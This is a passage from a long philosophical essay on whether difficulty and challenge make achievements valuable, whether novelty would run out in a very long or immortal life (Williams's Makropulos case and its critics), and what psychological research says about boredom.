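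If a storm turns the climber back just below the top, she loses the 7 points for the summit and keeps 10, although she has worked almost as hard. Hurka accepts this kind of result because he values success as well as the attempt.

The scoring has a loophole, since a climber could count each of her ten thousand footsteps as a separate goal. Hurka can close it by denying significant value to achievements whose smaller goals are all of the same repetitive type. But his account then supports the value of complex skill much better than the value of difficulty in general. A long trudge up a uniform slope is hard on the legs, but it would score very low because it involves almost no variety of tasks. Hurka also admits that he can't say why people value the brute strength in weightlifting but not in a pie-eating contest.

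Hurka thinks the climber has a further good that the man who left his phone behind does not. On his view, if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is also good, as when a person takes pleasure in a friend's happiness. The man may do everything she does and earn the same 17 points, but only she chooses the climb because it is hard. This second good depends on the first, so anyone who denies that difficulty is good can reject both.

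### Bradford on effort and the will

Bradford instead argued in *The Value of Achievements* (2012), and at greater length in her book *Achievement* (2015), that difficult things are valuable because people have to use their will to do them. She is a perfectionist, which means she thinks a good life consists in developing and using characteristically human capacities. Perfectionists usually consider reason the most important of these capacities, and Bradford adds the will.

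Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that leads to some result. The result itself may be worthless, like standing on a summit. The competence requirement excludes lucky accidents, such as following a dowsing rod across a desert and tripping over buried treasure. Dunkle explains that Bradford measures difficulty by how much intense effort the person feels, which has to be more than that kind of activity usually takes. Mild effort doesn't count however long it lasts, since otherwise a month of watching television could count as harder than a sprint.

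Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, describes Bradford's example of two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the ordinary frustrations of writing. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the work agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more because of the added difficulty.

On this view, an unfit tourist who struggles to the top of the mountain may achieve more than a guide who strolls up beside him. The man fetching his phone also gets full credit for his effort, although he hates it, while the cable-car passenger gets none.

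Bradford anticipates the complaint that, if challenge is good in itself, people have a reason to wash their clothes with a washboard. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a post that summarises her book, she replies that they usually have more valuable achievements to spend the time on. She adds that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could buy better, so wanting to do things the hard way isn't so odd. The first reply is fair, but the second is weaker than it seems, because home bakers may like the smell, the feel of the dough and the pleasure of feeding their friends. If difficulty were the main attraction, washing clothes by hand should be nearly as popular as baking bread.

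### Wanting the summit for the sake of the climb

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who writes about games, offers an explanation of why people still bake bread but don't use washboards. He distinguishes achievement play, in which people play in order to win, from striving play, in which they take on the aim of winning so that they can have the struggle. In *Games and the art of agency*, he describes striving play as taking on ends temporarily for the sake of an experience. This reverses the usual order, in which people choose a means because they want the end.

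The climber may not care about being on the summit, and next week she may aim for another one. But while she is climbing, she has to sincerely want to reach this one, or she will turn back at the first difficult move and miss the struggle she came for. Camp, discussing Nguyen's account, points out that people often adopt temporary aims like these outside games, as when they take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company.

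The storm means failure for a player who came to succeed, but one who came for the struggle has had most of it and may go home happy. Neither has any reason to take the cable car for the last stretch, because riding would spoil the success for one and cut short the struggle for the other.

Nguyen thinks much of the value of games lies in how the struggle feels to the player, including the beauty of the player's own movements. In a symposium on Nguyen's book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), Hurka agrees that these experiences are valuable but doubts that they account for as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. He adds that beauty and difficulty tend to occur together in games, so it is hard to tell which one players care about.

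In his reply, *Defending Games*, Nguyen points out that climbing guidebooks help to separate the two. Most of them rate each climb once for difficulty and once for quality, which depends on how interesting and elegant the movements are. Some easy climbs get four stars for quality and some very hard ones get none, and many visiting climbers look for stars before difficulty. Nguyen says he is much better at intellectual games than at climbing, but he climbs because he loves the way it makes him move. Hurka could answer that doing something you are bad at is a greater achievement, but this wouldn't explain why some easy climbs get more stars than very hard ones.

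If Nguyen is right, much of the value of difficulty is instrumental. A climber needs a hard route to feel her abilities stretched to their limit and just enough for the climb. Nguyen also finds beauty in ease, and even in comic failure at simple tasks. Someone who wants to keep challenge for Nguyen's reasons should want to keep the challenges that feel worthwhile and could drop the rest.

### A screen with "YOU WIN" on it

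In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that future people will need goals that are good to pursue, not just good to satisfy. He considers a popular prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. He reasons that games take effort too, so people would want programs to help them with the hard parts. It would then be simpler to make the games easier, and eventually everyone would sit forever in front of a screen that read "YOU WIN". He would remove "low-quality work to make way for high-quality work", which is close to Hurka's low opinion of repetitive tasks.

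Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals whose results matter more than the pursuit. If a scientist has spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer and an alien offers her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs any fun she might have had finding it herself. Likewise, a doctor whose patient has collapsed in the summit café should take the cable car instead of climbing.

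His general point is that people should value whole histories as well as final states. One reader objected that a person's memories are part of the final state, so nothing is missing from it. But if an engineer gave the cable-car passenger a perfect false memory of having climbed, the passenger and the climber could be in the same state at the summit after quite different mornings. The objection works only for someone who doesn't care whether the memory is true.

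Yudkowsky cares a great deal about whether a challenge is real. He wants a runner to race with her own skill against real rivals, with a real chance of losing. If hidden machines ensured that every climber reached the top, he would presumably think the climbers had lost something, even if they never found out. He says that he does not want to become "a happy blob", but he has no further argument for people who would prefer to sit back and enjoy themselves.

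Another reader's experience counts against a future made up of games. He enjoyed an online game for a year, then began writing scripts to get through the dull parts. He noticed that an extremely efficient method is an invention in the real world but cheating in a game. Suits's lusory attitude requires players to accept that restriction on efficient methods. Some people can accept it for an afternoon, but might find it much harder if games were their only outlet for ingenuity.

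### Difficulty as a price or a sign

The opposing view is that people accept difficulty only as a means to things they want. They buy dishwashers and install lifts, and few feel that their lives are worse for it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer went further, arguing that striving is a kind of pain because people notice whatever blocks them and overlook whatever goes smoothly.

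Dunkle, who sides with Nietzsche against Schopenhauer, replies that the strain of writing feels nothing like a headache, and that an artist doesn't regret that a successful project was hard. He is right about the headache, but the artist may be glad of the result despite the effort. He also proposes a better test, which is to offer her an easier project with the same beauty, pay and acclaim. He doubts that she would clearly choose it, but it isn't clear that she would turn it down either.

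Psychologists give each side some support. *The Value of Effort in Actions and Thoughts Derives From How It Serves Our Goals* argues that people value effort to the extent that it helps them reach a goal and is no greater than the goal requires, though it allows that some effortful activity also has value in itself. A 2025 paper by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht, listed in Hidden Brain's *Doing it the Hard Way*, reports experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning.

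Opponents still have to explain why people admire the climber and not the passenger. They can say that difficulty is a sign of other admirable qualities, such as skill or devotion. A hard climb is good evidence of strength and nerve, and Jones's novel is better evidence of determination than Smith's.

Using an ability seems to matter as well as having it. Suppose a scan proved that a woman who had stayed at home had the strength, skill and nerve to climb the mountain. She still would not have done what the climber did. Hirji gives the case of a violinist who injures his wrist just before a concert for which he has practised for months. He has all the skill he would have shown, but he has achieved less than if he had played. This answers the view that difficulty matters only as a sign of ability, because better evidence of ability would then make difficulty unnecessary. But it doesn't show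 that the ability has to be hard to use.

### Counting blades of grass

If difficulty is good in itself, a hard task with no other merit should still be worth something. John Tasioulas, who thinks the main good of games is play rather than achievement, objected that Hurka's view implies people should take up games such as counting every blade of grass on a lawn.

Hurka can answer that his account allows him to dismiss achievements like the counting, which consists of one small task repeated thousands of times. Bradford cannot dismiss it as easily, because on her account the counting has some value if the counter is competent and the work takes intense effort. She has to say that almost anything else would be a better use of his time. That position is consistent, but it will seem wrong to anyone who thinks the counting has no value.

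Nguyen has an example that Hurka can't dismiss as repetitive. The critic J. C. Lawrence reviewed two long, complicated board games about nineteenth-century railway companies, which Nguyen estimates are about equally hard. Lawrence gave one 9.5 out of 10 and called it engrossing. He gave the other 3.5 because it offered little beyond calculation. Difficulty can't explain a six-point gap between equally hard games, but it could still add to the value of both. *Games and the Good Life* defends a mixed view like this, in which play and achievement are each part of the value of games.

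Dunkle discusses a writer who injects himself with capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, before starting an essay. On Bradford's account, the pain will usually make him write less competently, but if it doesn't, it makes the essay a greater achievement. Dunkle finds this absurd. He would measure difficulty by the effort the average competitor would need, so the injection adds nothing to the achievement unless other writers inject themselves too. By the same measure, a climber who fills her rucksack with stones doesn't make her climb a greater achievement.

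But refusing the cable car is also a needless difficulty. If the climber's competitors include everyone who goes up the mountain, most of whom ride, her walk looks as needlessly hard as carrying a rucksack of stones, whereas if they include only climbers, its difficulty counts in full. Dunkle thinks conventional restrictions do count, as the arbitrary rules of baseball do, but he doesn't say how to decide who the competitors are. His account therefore rules out the injection more easily than it explains the value of the climb.

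One objection to this view is that the difficulty of a genocide does not make it even slightly better. Hurka suggests that defenders can retreat to a weaker claim, that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. This is enough to defend games, but it makes the value of difficulty depend on the aim.

### The easy masterpiece

The reverse test is a great work that took its maker almost no effort. Suppose a virtuoso effortlessly plays one of Paganini's caprices, which are among the hardest pieces for the violin. On Bradford's account, the performance is an achievement by the standards of violinists in general but not for him, because he hardly used his will. Hirji finds this implausible. A violinist who has practised for months would be proud of playing without strain, because the ease shows how far he has developed his skill.

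A defender could explain part of the virtuoso's case by saying that the real achievement was the training, but the violinist with the injured wrist had trained just as hard and still missed something. Training explains even less about a poet who has hardly practised but writes superb short poems in sudden bursts of inspiration. Dunkle can count her poems as great achievements because other poets would have to struggle to write them. But this makes her own effort irrelevant, so he can no longer say that the struggle was good for the person who went through it.

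Hirji's most serious objection concerns obstacles that nobody should have to face. She adapts Virginia Woolf's example of a brother and sister with equal talent for poetry in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and time to write, and he produces classics. Judith has housework and a forced marriage, and she writes a few mediocre sonnets. On Bradford's account, if Judith struggled more than William, her achievement has more of the central value than his does, and more than it would have had if she had shared his advantages and written better poems. Bradford can reply that William's poems have other kinds of value and that Judith's determination was remarkable. Both points are true, but the injustice still kept Judith from using her talent fully.

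Hirji concludes that the will is one capacity among several. Judith achieved a great deal through determination but little as a poet. The virtuoso also achieved a great deal, but as a musician and with little determination. This view explains the examples better than one based on effort alone, and it gives challenge a smaller role. A person who never had to struggle would leave one valuable capacity unused, but could still have a life full of achievement.

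### Practice and tourism

People who praise challenge often praise novelty too, but either can exist without the other. If a man runs up the same mountain every Sunday and stopped improving years ago, the run is still hard, but he learns almost nothing from it. A tourist who takes a cable car up a different mountain each day sees something new every time without having to try.

A person can also renew a challenge more easily than novelty. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky jokes that Peer could solve his problem by becoming stupid enough to find table legs difficult again. Suits's definition suggests the gentler method of adding a rule. Peer could carve with his left hand, and then blindfolded. Each rule would give him something to learn at first, but once he had learned it, only the difficulty would remain. Yudkowsky writes that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun", because nobody can have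 the same insight twice. But the runner can always make a familiar mountain run harder by putting another stone in his rucksack.

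## Whether novelty would run out in a very long life

A runner can always make a mountain route harder by carrying more weight, but after enough runs he will find nothing new on it. If people lived for thousands of years, the same might become true of everything they did. The British philosopher Bernard Williams believed it would, and in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) he concluded that it is good that people die. Some of his critics think people would never run out of new things to care about, while others think a person could live happily without new ones.

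### Elina Makropulos at 342

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, which Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos's father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested on her an elixir that stops ageing for three hundred years. She is now 342, having stopped ageing at 42, and no longer cares about anything. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies.

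Williams thinks that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of Elina's character had already happened to her. She still has what he calls conditional desires, which people have only on the assumption that they will go on living. Someone with toothache, for example, wants to see a dentist but doesn't stay alive in order to see one. Elina no longer has any categorical desires, which give a person a reason to be alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or watch a daughter grow up.

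Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs the argument in detail. A shorter version goes like this:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. Someone with a settled character can have only a limited number of them, and would exhaust each one in a finite time.
3. Once they had all gone, she would be permanently and intolerably bored.
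4. She could escape by acquiring a different character with different desires, but then the later life would not be hers, or would contain nothing she now hopes for.
5. So an endless life would become either tedious or not worth her wanting.

Williams is vague about how much of her present character the later person must share. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, separates two requirements Williams seems to have in mind. The future person has to be her, and the future life has to appeal to her as she is now.

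Elina is weak evidence because Čapek invented her. Robert Heinlein's character Lazarus Long lives for more than 2,000 years before he wants to die, and another novelist could have written someone who never does. Elina has also outlived everyone she loved as a young woman, because no one else in her story lives as long. Her coldness could come from grief as easily as from a shortage of new experiences.

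### Pleasures that can be repeated

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer argues in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that people would not exhaust all their desires. Some pleasures do run out. For example, a man who climbs a mountain only to prove that he can has no reason to climb it again. But Fischer thinks people can keep enjoying others, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, as long as they space them out and mix them. The philosopher Corliss Lamont made a similar point about water, which he still loved after drinking it for 62 years.

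Lamont's example doesn't answer Williams's argument, since thirst is a conditional desire and hardly anyone stays alive for a glass of water. Music is a better example, because someone might well want to live to hear more of it. In a later essay, *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman doubts that such pleasures could keep anyone going for billions of years. Boredom can interrupt them even now, and a bored person usually has pleasant things to do but none that seem interesting and worthwhile.

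If Fischer is right, a person might want to go on living after novelty had run out, but he hasn't shown that novelty would last. His argument may reassure people who fear Elina's boredom, but it doesn't address the concern that Peer, the contented carver of table legs, has a poor life. Fischer agrees that a life of repeatable pleasures alone would leave out much of what people care about, including love and great achievements.

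### A library that keeps growing

In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) also deny that the number of projects is limited. They think Williams and those who agree with him picture life as a library with a fixed stock of books, which an immortal reader must eventually finish, but real libraries grow. If writers produce a hundred good novels a year and a woman reads one a week, her backlog grows by 48 novels a year. She can also reread an old favourite after another century of experience and notice things she missed.

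Their other main example is medicine, where new diseases keep appearing. This is an odd example to rely on for a very long future, because machines might cure diseases faster than they arise, and few people would want others to keep falling ill just to give researchers something to live for.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan has a reply to the growing library. He imagines someone who has done mathematics for a million years and finds a new problem, "but so what?" Solving it gives him nothing he hasn't had many times already. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this treats everything people enjoy as a source of information. Nobody says that they have had many friends and got what there is to get out of them. This answer is convincing about friends, who matter to people as particular people and not as sources of facts, but less convincing about mathematics, where much of the appeal is in finding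 something out.

Gorman thinks the library that matters is a personal one, containing only the pursuits that can really interest a given person. That library won't necessarily grow as new pursuits appear in the world. Nobody in 1950 could have known that computer hacking would become a possible way of life, but its arrival added nothing to the libraries of people who find computers dull. Gorman also gives the example of wanting to love opera to share a grandmother's passion, and failing after repeated attempts.

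A single project that never ends might be enough to keep a very long life interesting. Jeremy Wisnewski, another of Williams's critics, suggests a musician who sets out to master every instrument and invents a new one whenever she finishes. Gorman doubts that each new instrument would offer an interestingly different challenge, and suspects the musician would end up inventing them just to have something to do. Gorman instead proposes a painter who always wants to paint her best picture yet. She can never complete this project, and it could take her through endless styles and subjects. But a goal that can't be completed won't necessarily stay interesting, and no painter has lived long enough to pursue this one for even two centuries.

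### What kind of boredom Williams needs

People are often bored in lives they are glad to have, so Fischer asks why boredom should ruin an endless life when it doesn't ruin an ordinary one. Gorman answers that Williams is worried about permanent boredom, not the passing kind. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row may be sick of it but love it again a few months later. After a hundred viewings, she may never enjoy it again, however long she waits. Gorman calls this "insurmountable boredom", and Williams fears that a person could come to feel it about life as a whole.

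In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) deny that Williams has shown this would have to happen. They draw on psychological work on how boredom arises, and distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, which pervades a person's life. Repetition most obviously causes the situational kind. A pianist who has played one sonata too often is bored with that sonata, whereas Elina is bored with everything. Since the two kinds are only loosely linked, centuries of repetition would not necessarily make someone like Elina. This is a good reply to anyone who blames repetition itself, but it is less effective against Gorman's version of the argument, in which the boredom comes from having nothing left to care about.

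Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish content-boredom, in which a person has no categorical desires left, from motivation-boredom, in which she has them but can't get herself to act. Motivation-boredom might arise because, as the philosopher Todd May puts it, "There would always be time." A would-be novelist with eternity ahead of her might never start writing. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that only someone who couldn't die at all would have this problem. A person immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident, and the longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated that such people would live for 5,775 years on average.

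But that is a risk of death of about 1 in 5,775 each year, which is unlikely to motivate anyone to work. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, gives a better answer, that deadlines don't have to come from death. He imagines a very long-lived philosophy professor with fifty years left on his contract. A daughter's childhood would also end in under twenty years, however long her parents had left to live.

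### A character that changes slowly

Other critics deny that a person who acquires new desires has lost her stake in the future. Aaron Smuts points out that people already live by an evolving, overlapping set of categorical desires. Suppose a woman lives for five things: her daughter, her cello, a history of her town, an old boat and a campaign against a dam. Every twenty years, one of them gives way to something new. After a century, none of the original five is left, but she has never lost more than one at a time.

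Thompson (2018), in *Intimations of immortality*, suggests that people could also keep some of their most important desires while cycling through others. The woman might play the cello throughout while the other four things changed. This makes it easier to see her at 500 as the same person, though it requires at least one interest that never wears out.

Williams could still ask why a thirty-year-old should hope to be alive at 500, if nobody then will remember the boat or the dam. She may have no reason to. But at thirty she has reasons to reach fifty, and at fifty she will have reasons to reach seventy. A person can always have a reason to live a little longer without ever having a reason to live for ever. Elina only had to decide whether to live another three hundred years, because that was how long each dose of the elixir lasted.

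Mitchell-Yellin thinks philosophers should ask about a person's values instead of her desires, because people can desire something yet feel alienated from it and no longer see any point in it. In his view, the greatest danger in a very long life is that the things a person values will disappear from the world. A man devoted to a language with few speakers may never tire of it, but after a thousand years he could be the only one who speaks it.

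### Long lives and endless lives

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler accepts that a person with a constant character would exhaust her categorical desires, but he denies that this problem is specific to immortality. According to a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he reasons that if the number of such desires is limited, they will run out after some finite time, so a person who lives that long will face the problem whether or not she ever dies.

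If someone's character has room for 200 projects and each takes her fifteen years, she will finish them all after 3,000 years. With Austad's average lifespan and a constant risk of accident, about 59% of people would live that long, but only about one in 33 million would reach 100,000 years. In practice, then, whether novelty runs out depends on how long a person lives compared with how long her projects last. Even if Williams is right about eternal life, his argument gives someone deciding whether to live to 500 little reason to worry.

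Scheffler also thinks Williams noticed a real tension in human life. People are happiest when something absorbs them so fully that they forget themselves, yet they want to go on living as themselves. Scheffler writes that "one's reasons to live are, in a sense, reasons not to live as oneself". This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a cellist who forgets herself while playing still relies on her own taste and training.

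### If the tendency to be bored is contingent

Thompson also argues that the human disposition to boredom is "radically contingent", meaning that people could have lacked it. The philosopher Connie Rosati points out that some people find nearly everything interesting and others are content with very little. If they are right, Williams has described what might happen to people with a certain temperament.

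Greene compares boredom to chronic anxiety. An anxiety disorder can develop naturally from a person's experiences, and medication can relieve it by changing her brain. Nobody thinks a patient who recovers has become someone else. If a thousand-year-old's boredom also depends on the state of her brain, doctors could in principle relieve it too. Williams could object that being bored by repetition is part of her character. But medication could suppress that tendency without removing it, so he would have to claim that she can't remain herself unless she actually gets bored, which is hard to believe.

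If Williams is right, someone who lives long enough may get bored of everything, and she will have to decide whether to treat the boredom, put up with it or die. His argument doesn't settle that choice, but it suggests what a treatment would need to achieve. He describes Elina's boredom as a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to the poverty of her relation to the world. A drug that removed only the reaction would leave that relation as poor as before, and by Williams's standard she would have no more reason to live. Gorman makes a similar point with an Eternally Sleeping Beauty, who is never bored but has no categorical desires.

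A useful treatment would have to give Elina something to live for. Greene's other comparison, with depression, fits this better, because depressed people often lose their categorical desires and medication can help restore them. If a drug revived Elina's love of singing, most people would call it a recovery. If it gave her a passion for table legs instead, Williams could again ask whether she had any reason to want the life it saved. Pearce's painless signal would not avoid the problem, because it can steer her away from stale activities only if a fresher one is available.

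### Who can judge in advance

Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine getting bored with life, wondered whether Williams was simply "more easily bored than I". Greene notes A. W. Moore's suggestion that whether a reader sides with Nagel or Williams depends more on temperament than on evidence. In *Immortality and Meaning*, Burley (2009) goes further and proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims.

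From the same uncertainty, Gorman draws the more definite conclusion that nobody should be confident about either taking or refusing an elixir of immortality. Some people might be able to live forever without insurmountable boredom, but nobody can assess the traits this depends on until she has lived for a very long time. Someone who is curious at forty knows only that her curiosity has lasted forty years. Ordinary decision theory doesn't help either, because a 3% chance of an infinitely bad outcome has the same expected value, minus infinity, as a certainty of one.

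The warning applies best to an irreversible choice. If the elixir wears off, as Elina's did, a person can take one dose, see how she feels after three hundred years and then decide whether to take another. She doesn't have to predict her own boredom, and the risk of an infinitely bad outcome disappears as long as she can always stop.

### Will the most interesting things be over soon?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom argues that interestingness will peak around the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and will decline afterwards. Some discoveries matter more than others, and a civilisation can make each one, such as the discovery of evolution, only once. A civilisation that had understood nearly everything important would have only details left to fill in.

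A common reply is that ideas combine, and the number of combinations grows without limit. Mill's fear that composers would run out of tunes is a good test of this. If each note can be any of twelve, there are 12⁸, or about 430 million, possible sequences of eight notes. Someone who listened for sixteen hours a day, at ten seconds a tune, would hear them all in about 204 years, which is within Elina's lifetime. But there are 12¹⁶ sequences of sixteen notes, and at twenty seconds each, the same listener would need about 176 billion years to hear them all.

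Most of those tunes would sound aimless, and the good ones would often resemble each other. A listener who has learned how one kind of tune works also learns less from the next tune of that kind, which is the point Kagan makes about mathematics. So the number of combinations is a poor guide to how much is left to learn.

Endless novelty is also compatible with Bostrom's forecast. Suppose a civilisation makes its discoveries in order of importance, and the kth one has importance 1/k². Discoveries never run out, but the first ten account for about 94% of their total importance. The forecast fails only if later discoveries stop getting less important, or if people reach them enough faster to compensate. Nobody knows how importance falls off, and the answer may differ between physics, where there might be a final theory, and music, where nobody expects one.

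Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin accept that we might run out of basic scientific truths to discover, but they reply that applying those truths to economic, environmental and medical problems would still be interesting. In Bostrom's imagined future, machines would do that work too. Even if she still had plenty of facts to learn, a scientist who cared about being useful would then live in a world where she could no longer act on that value, which is the danger Mitchell-Yellin describes.

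But a discovery that a civilisation made long ago can still be new to a person. A student who works out for herself why there are infinitely many prime numbers has a real insight, although Euclid gave a proof more than two thousand years ago. If discovery stopped tomorrow, she would still have more left to learn than anyone born before her, and catching up would take her centuries. The decline Bostrom describes would therefore hurt people who want to be first much sooner than people who only want to understand.

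### Bigger minds

Yudkowsky is more hopeful about those centuries. In *Complex Novelty*, he admits that a quicker learner uses up novelty faster, because she sees sooner that different problems are variations on one idea. But a more intelligent mind can also reach more insights. He points out that human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, but the range of things humans can find interesting is far more than a few times larger. He therefore expects a mind that kept growing to gain new things to learn much faster than it could use them up.

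A simple count supports him. A memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ different states, so adding a single bit doubles the number. In an endless life, a mind must grow to avoid repetition, because a mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states and must eventually repeat one. Anything as large as a brain would take so long to do this that the limit hardly matters, and Kagan's immortal mathematician would have lost interest long before then.

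Yudkowsky also needs some assurance that the new insights would not all be versions of old ones. His example is the Busy Beaver sequence. For each number n, it gives the largest number of steps that a simple computing machine with n internal states can take before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, which mathematicians proved only in 2024. No single method can produce every value, so finding more will always require new ideas.

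That is strong evidence that mathematics, at least, can't run out. But it is little evidence that a given person would care, and few people take an interest in Busy Beaver numbers. Growth also raises Williams's question in a new form. A woman whose mind became a thousand times larger might find her cello and her boat as dull as a baby's rattle. She would always have more to learn, but she might no longer be someone whose future she could have hoped for at thirty.

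### Learning the same thing again

People could instead make old things feel new again by forgetting them, like the woman who erased her favourite novel from her memory every Sunday. Greene proposes that memories stay fairly accurate for the recent past and slowly fade, much as they do now. He argues that experiences bore people only when they seem repetitive, and that they seem so only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

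Fading memory greatly reduces the novelty an endless life requires. If a woman spends fifteen years on each pursuit and loses all memory of it three hundred years after giving it up, she needs only 21 pursuits to continue forever without anything seeming stale. After she gives up the first, the other twenty take her three hundred years, and she can then take up the first again as a beginner.

Gorman doubts that forgetting would work so neatly. People remember their graduation and forget an ordinary day ten days later, so they may forget last what interested them most. If the woman forgets how to play chess but knows that she mastered it long ago, doing it again may seem futile. Gorman compares her to a patient who can enjoy what she used to enjoy only if her therapist erases part of her memory. Some people would hate the idea, but others reread *Harry Potter* whenever their memory of it starts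 to fade. Nguyen's striving player, who adopts a goal for the sake of the struggle, would have little reason to mind having won before.

She could avoid the sense of futility by also forgetting that she had ever played. Gorman thinks that such a large break in memory might mean that she had not survived. Greene's gradual fading is less drastic, since each decade would overlap with the next. Adults have lost nearly all their memories of being two, but we still consider them the same people they were then.

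The clearest drawback is that nothing accumulates. The woman with 21 pursuits will never play chess better than someone can after fifteen years, no matter how many times she takes it up. She will also forget the people she loved, as Greene acknowledges. Yudkowsky's growing minds would keep what they had learned, but they would need new things for as long as they lived.

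## What boredom is for: the psychological evidence

The woman who cycles through 21 pursuits needs something to prompt her to leave each one. In people as they are now, boredom is one of the things that does this. If boredom has no other function, and a painless signal like the one Pearce proposes could replace it, people could give up the feeling and lose nothing. But they may also want, for its own sake, to be absorbed in what they do. If so, an edit that left them comfortable but unabsorbed would make them lose something they value, however good they felt.

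Psychologists have mostly studied how boredom works rather than the value of what it protects. Their theories differ on what triggers boredom, and therefore on what a substitute for boredom would have to detect.

### Attention and meaning

Van Tilburg and colleagues summarise a model by the psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson that traces boredom to a failure of attention, a failure of meaning, or both. A student who badly needs to pass statistics but can't follow the lecture has trouble paying attention. A volunteer who stuffs envelopes for a campaign he no longer believes in finds the job easy but sees no point in it.

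According to the model, the student will try to concentrate harder or find something at her level, while the volunteer will look for something more enjoyable. If it is right, a talk on the importance of statistics won't help the student, and easier envelopes won't help the volunteer.

Attention and boredom seem to affect each other. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes an experiment in which people rated their boredom during a long, monotonous task. Their initial ratings were unrelated to their early mistakes. After the first block of trials, people who had made more mistakes were more bored, and later, people who were more bored went on to make more mistakes. But attention can't be the whole explanation for boredom, because military drone operators report being bored while watching the screen.

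A lack of meaning is also different from a lack of novelty. Danckert and Elpidorou point out that a foreign language can be full of new sounds and still bore a listener who understands none of it, while a regular family meal offers little that is new and can mean a great deal. They use these examples to argue against the theory that boredom is simply a need for novelty. The distinction also means that a future with endless new things could still be boring.

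### What else one could be doing

Another explanation, from the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues, is that boredom tracks opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by carrying on. Suppose that reading a report is worth 5 to someone and her best alternative is worth 4. She should read on happily. If a friend then suggests a swim worth 9, the report should become boring, even though it hasn't changed.

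One experiment tested this almost directly. Some people sat with their thoughts in an empty room, and others sat in a room containing things like a half-finished Lego puzzle, which they were not allowed to touch. The people in the room with the Lego reported more boredom. A hidden camera showed that many people in both rooms broke the rules, either by playing with the objects or by getting up and pacing.

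The result fits the theory, but Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that the toys may have raised people's expectations of having something to do. They also object that effort and tiredness rise with opportunity cost, though neither is the same as boredom. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a person would want to stop what she is doing than why she feels bored rather than tired.

If opportunity cost is even part of the explanation, abundance won't cure boredom. As the alternatives improve, a person gives up more by staying with what she is doing, so someone surrounded by wonderful things to do might be bored by a good book that would delight her today. Pearce's signal fits this theory well because it works by comparing options.

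### Keeping engagement within a range

Danckert and Elpidorou's own theory is that people try to keep their minds engaged at a level that is neither too low nor too high. For someone to be bored, three things have to happen:

1. She has some level of engagement that she wants or expects.
2. She keeps track of how engaged she actually is.
3. She compares the two and finds that they don't match.

They define engagement as willingly putting in effort to get meaning or information in pursuit of a goal. The goal can be modest. Someone who wants to relax on a beach with a detective novel is engaged enough if the novel relaxes her, but it would not satisfy her on a day when she wanted to make progress with her work.

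The theory predicts that a repetitive task will bore people less if they expected it to be repetitive. Danckert and Elpidorou propose testing this by setting people's expectations and then giving them tasks that vary in how repetitive they are. The evidence so far is indirect. They report that people who planned for boredom during the COVID-19 pandemic had better mental health, but people who make plans may also cope better in general.

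Some neuroscientists think that the brain constantly works to reduce the errors in its predictions. If they are right, the theory also offers an explanation of why people don't just sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that boredom depends partly on how fast the errors are shrinking. In a dark room there are soon no errors left to reduce, and in front of random static they never get any smaller, so both are boring. A good conversation isn't boring because it keeps producing errors that a person can correct. This is close to Schmidhuber's mathematical definition of interestingness, but it is a claim about what people feel.

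A theory this flexible can explain any case of boredom, because a psychologist can always say afterwards that the bored person wanted more engagement, or less, than they got. The proposed experiment would avoid this problem by fixing the desired level in advance.

The theory also implies that an engineer could end boredom in two ways, by giving people more engaging lives or by lowering the engagement they want until it matches what their lives provide. Peer, the contented carver of table legs, wants exactly as much engagement as carving gives him, so by this theory nothing in him is malfunctioning. Someone who thinks he has gone wrong needs to explain why he should want more.

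Whichever theory is right, a drug could not remove boredom just by making people calmer or livelier. Wolff and colleagues note that some researchers have found boredom to be a state of low arousal, others of high arousal, and others of both. In one study that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people were prompted to report their mood when their heart rate changed, and no feeling had a definite bodily signature. Boredom more often went with low arousal, but the most common pattern of bodily changes linked to it included a raised heart rate.

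### Fifteen minutes with a button

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence of how much people dislike having nothing to do. It reports 11 studies, and in most of them people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with their thoughts. In one study, 15 people did this at home while another 15 read, listened to music or used the internet. On a nine-point enjoyment scale, the first group averaged 3.2 and the second 6.9.

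In the most famous of the studies, people first felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that gave the same shock. Among those who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people seem to prefer doing something to doing nothing, "even if that something is negative".

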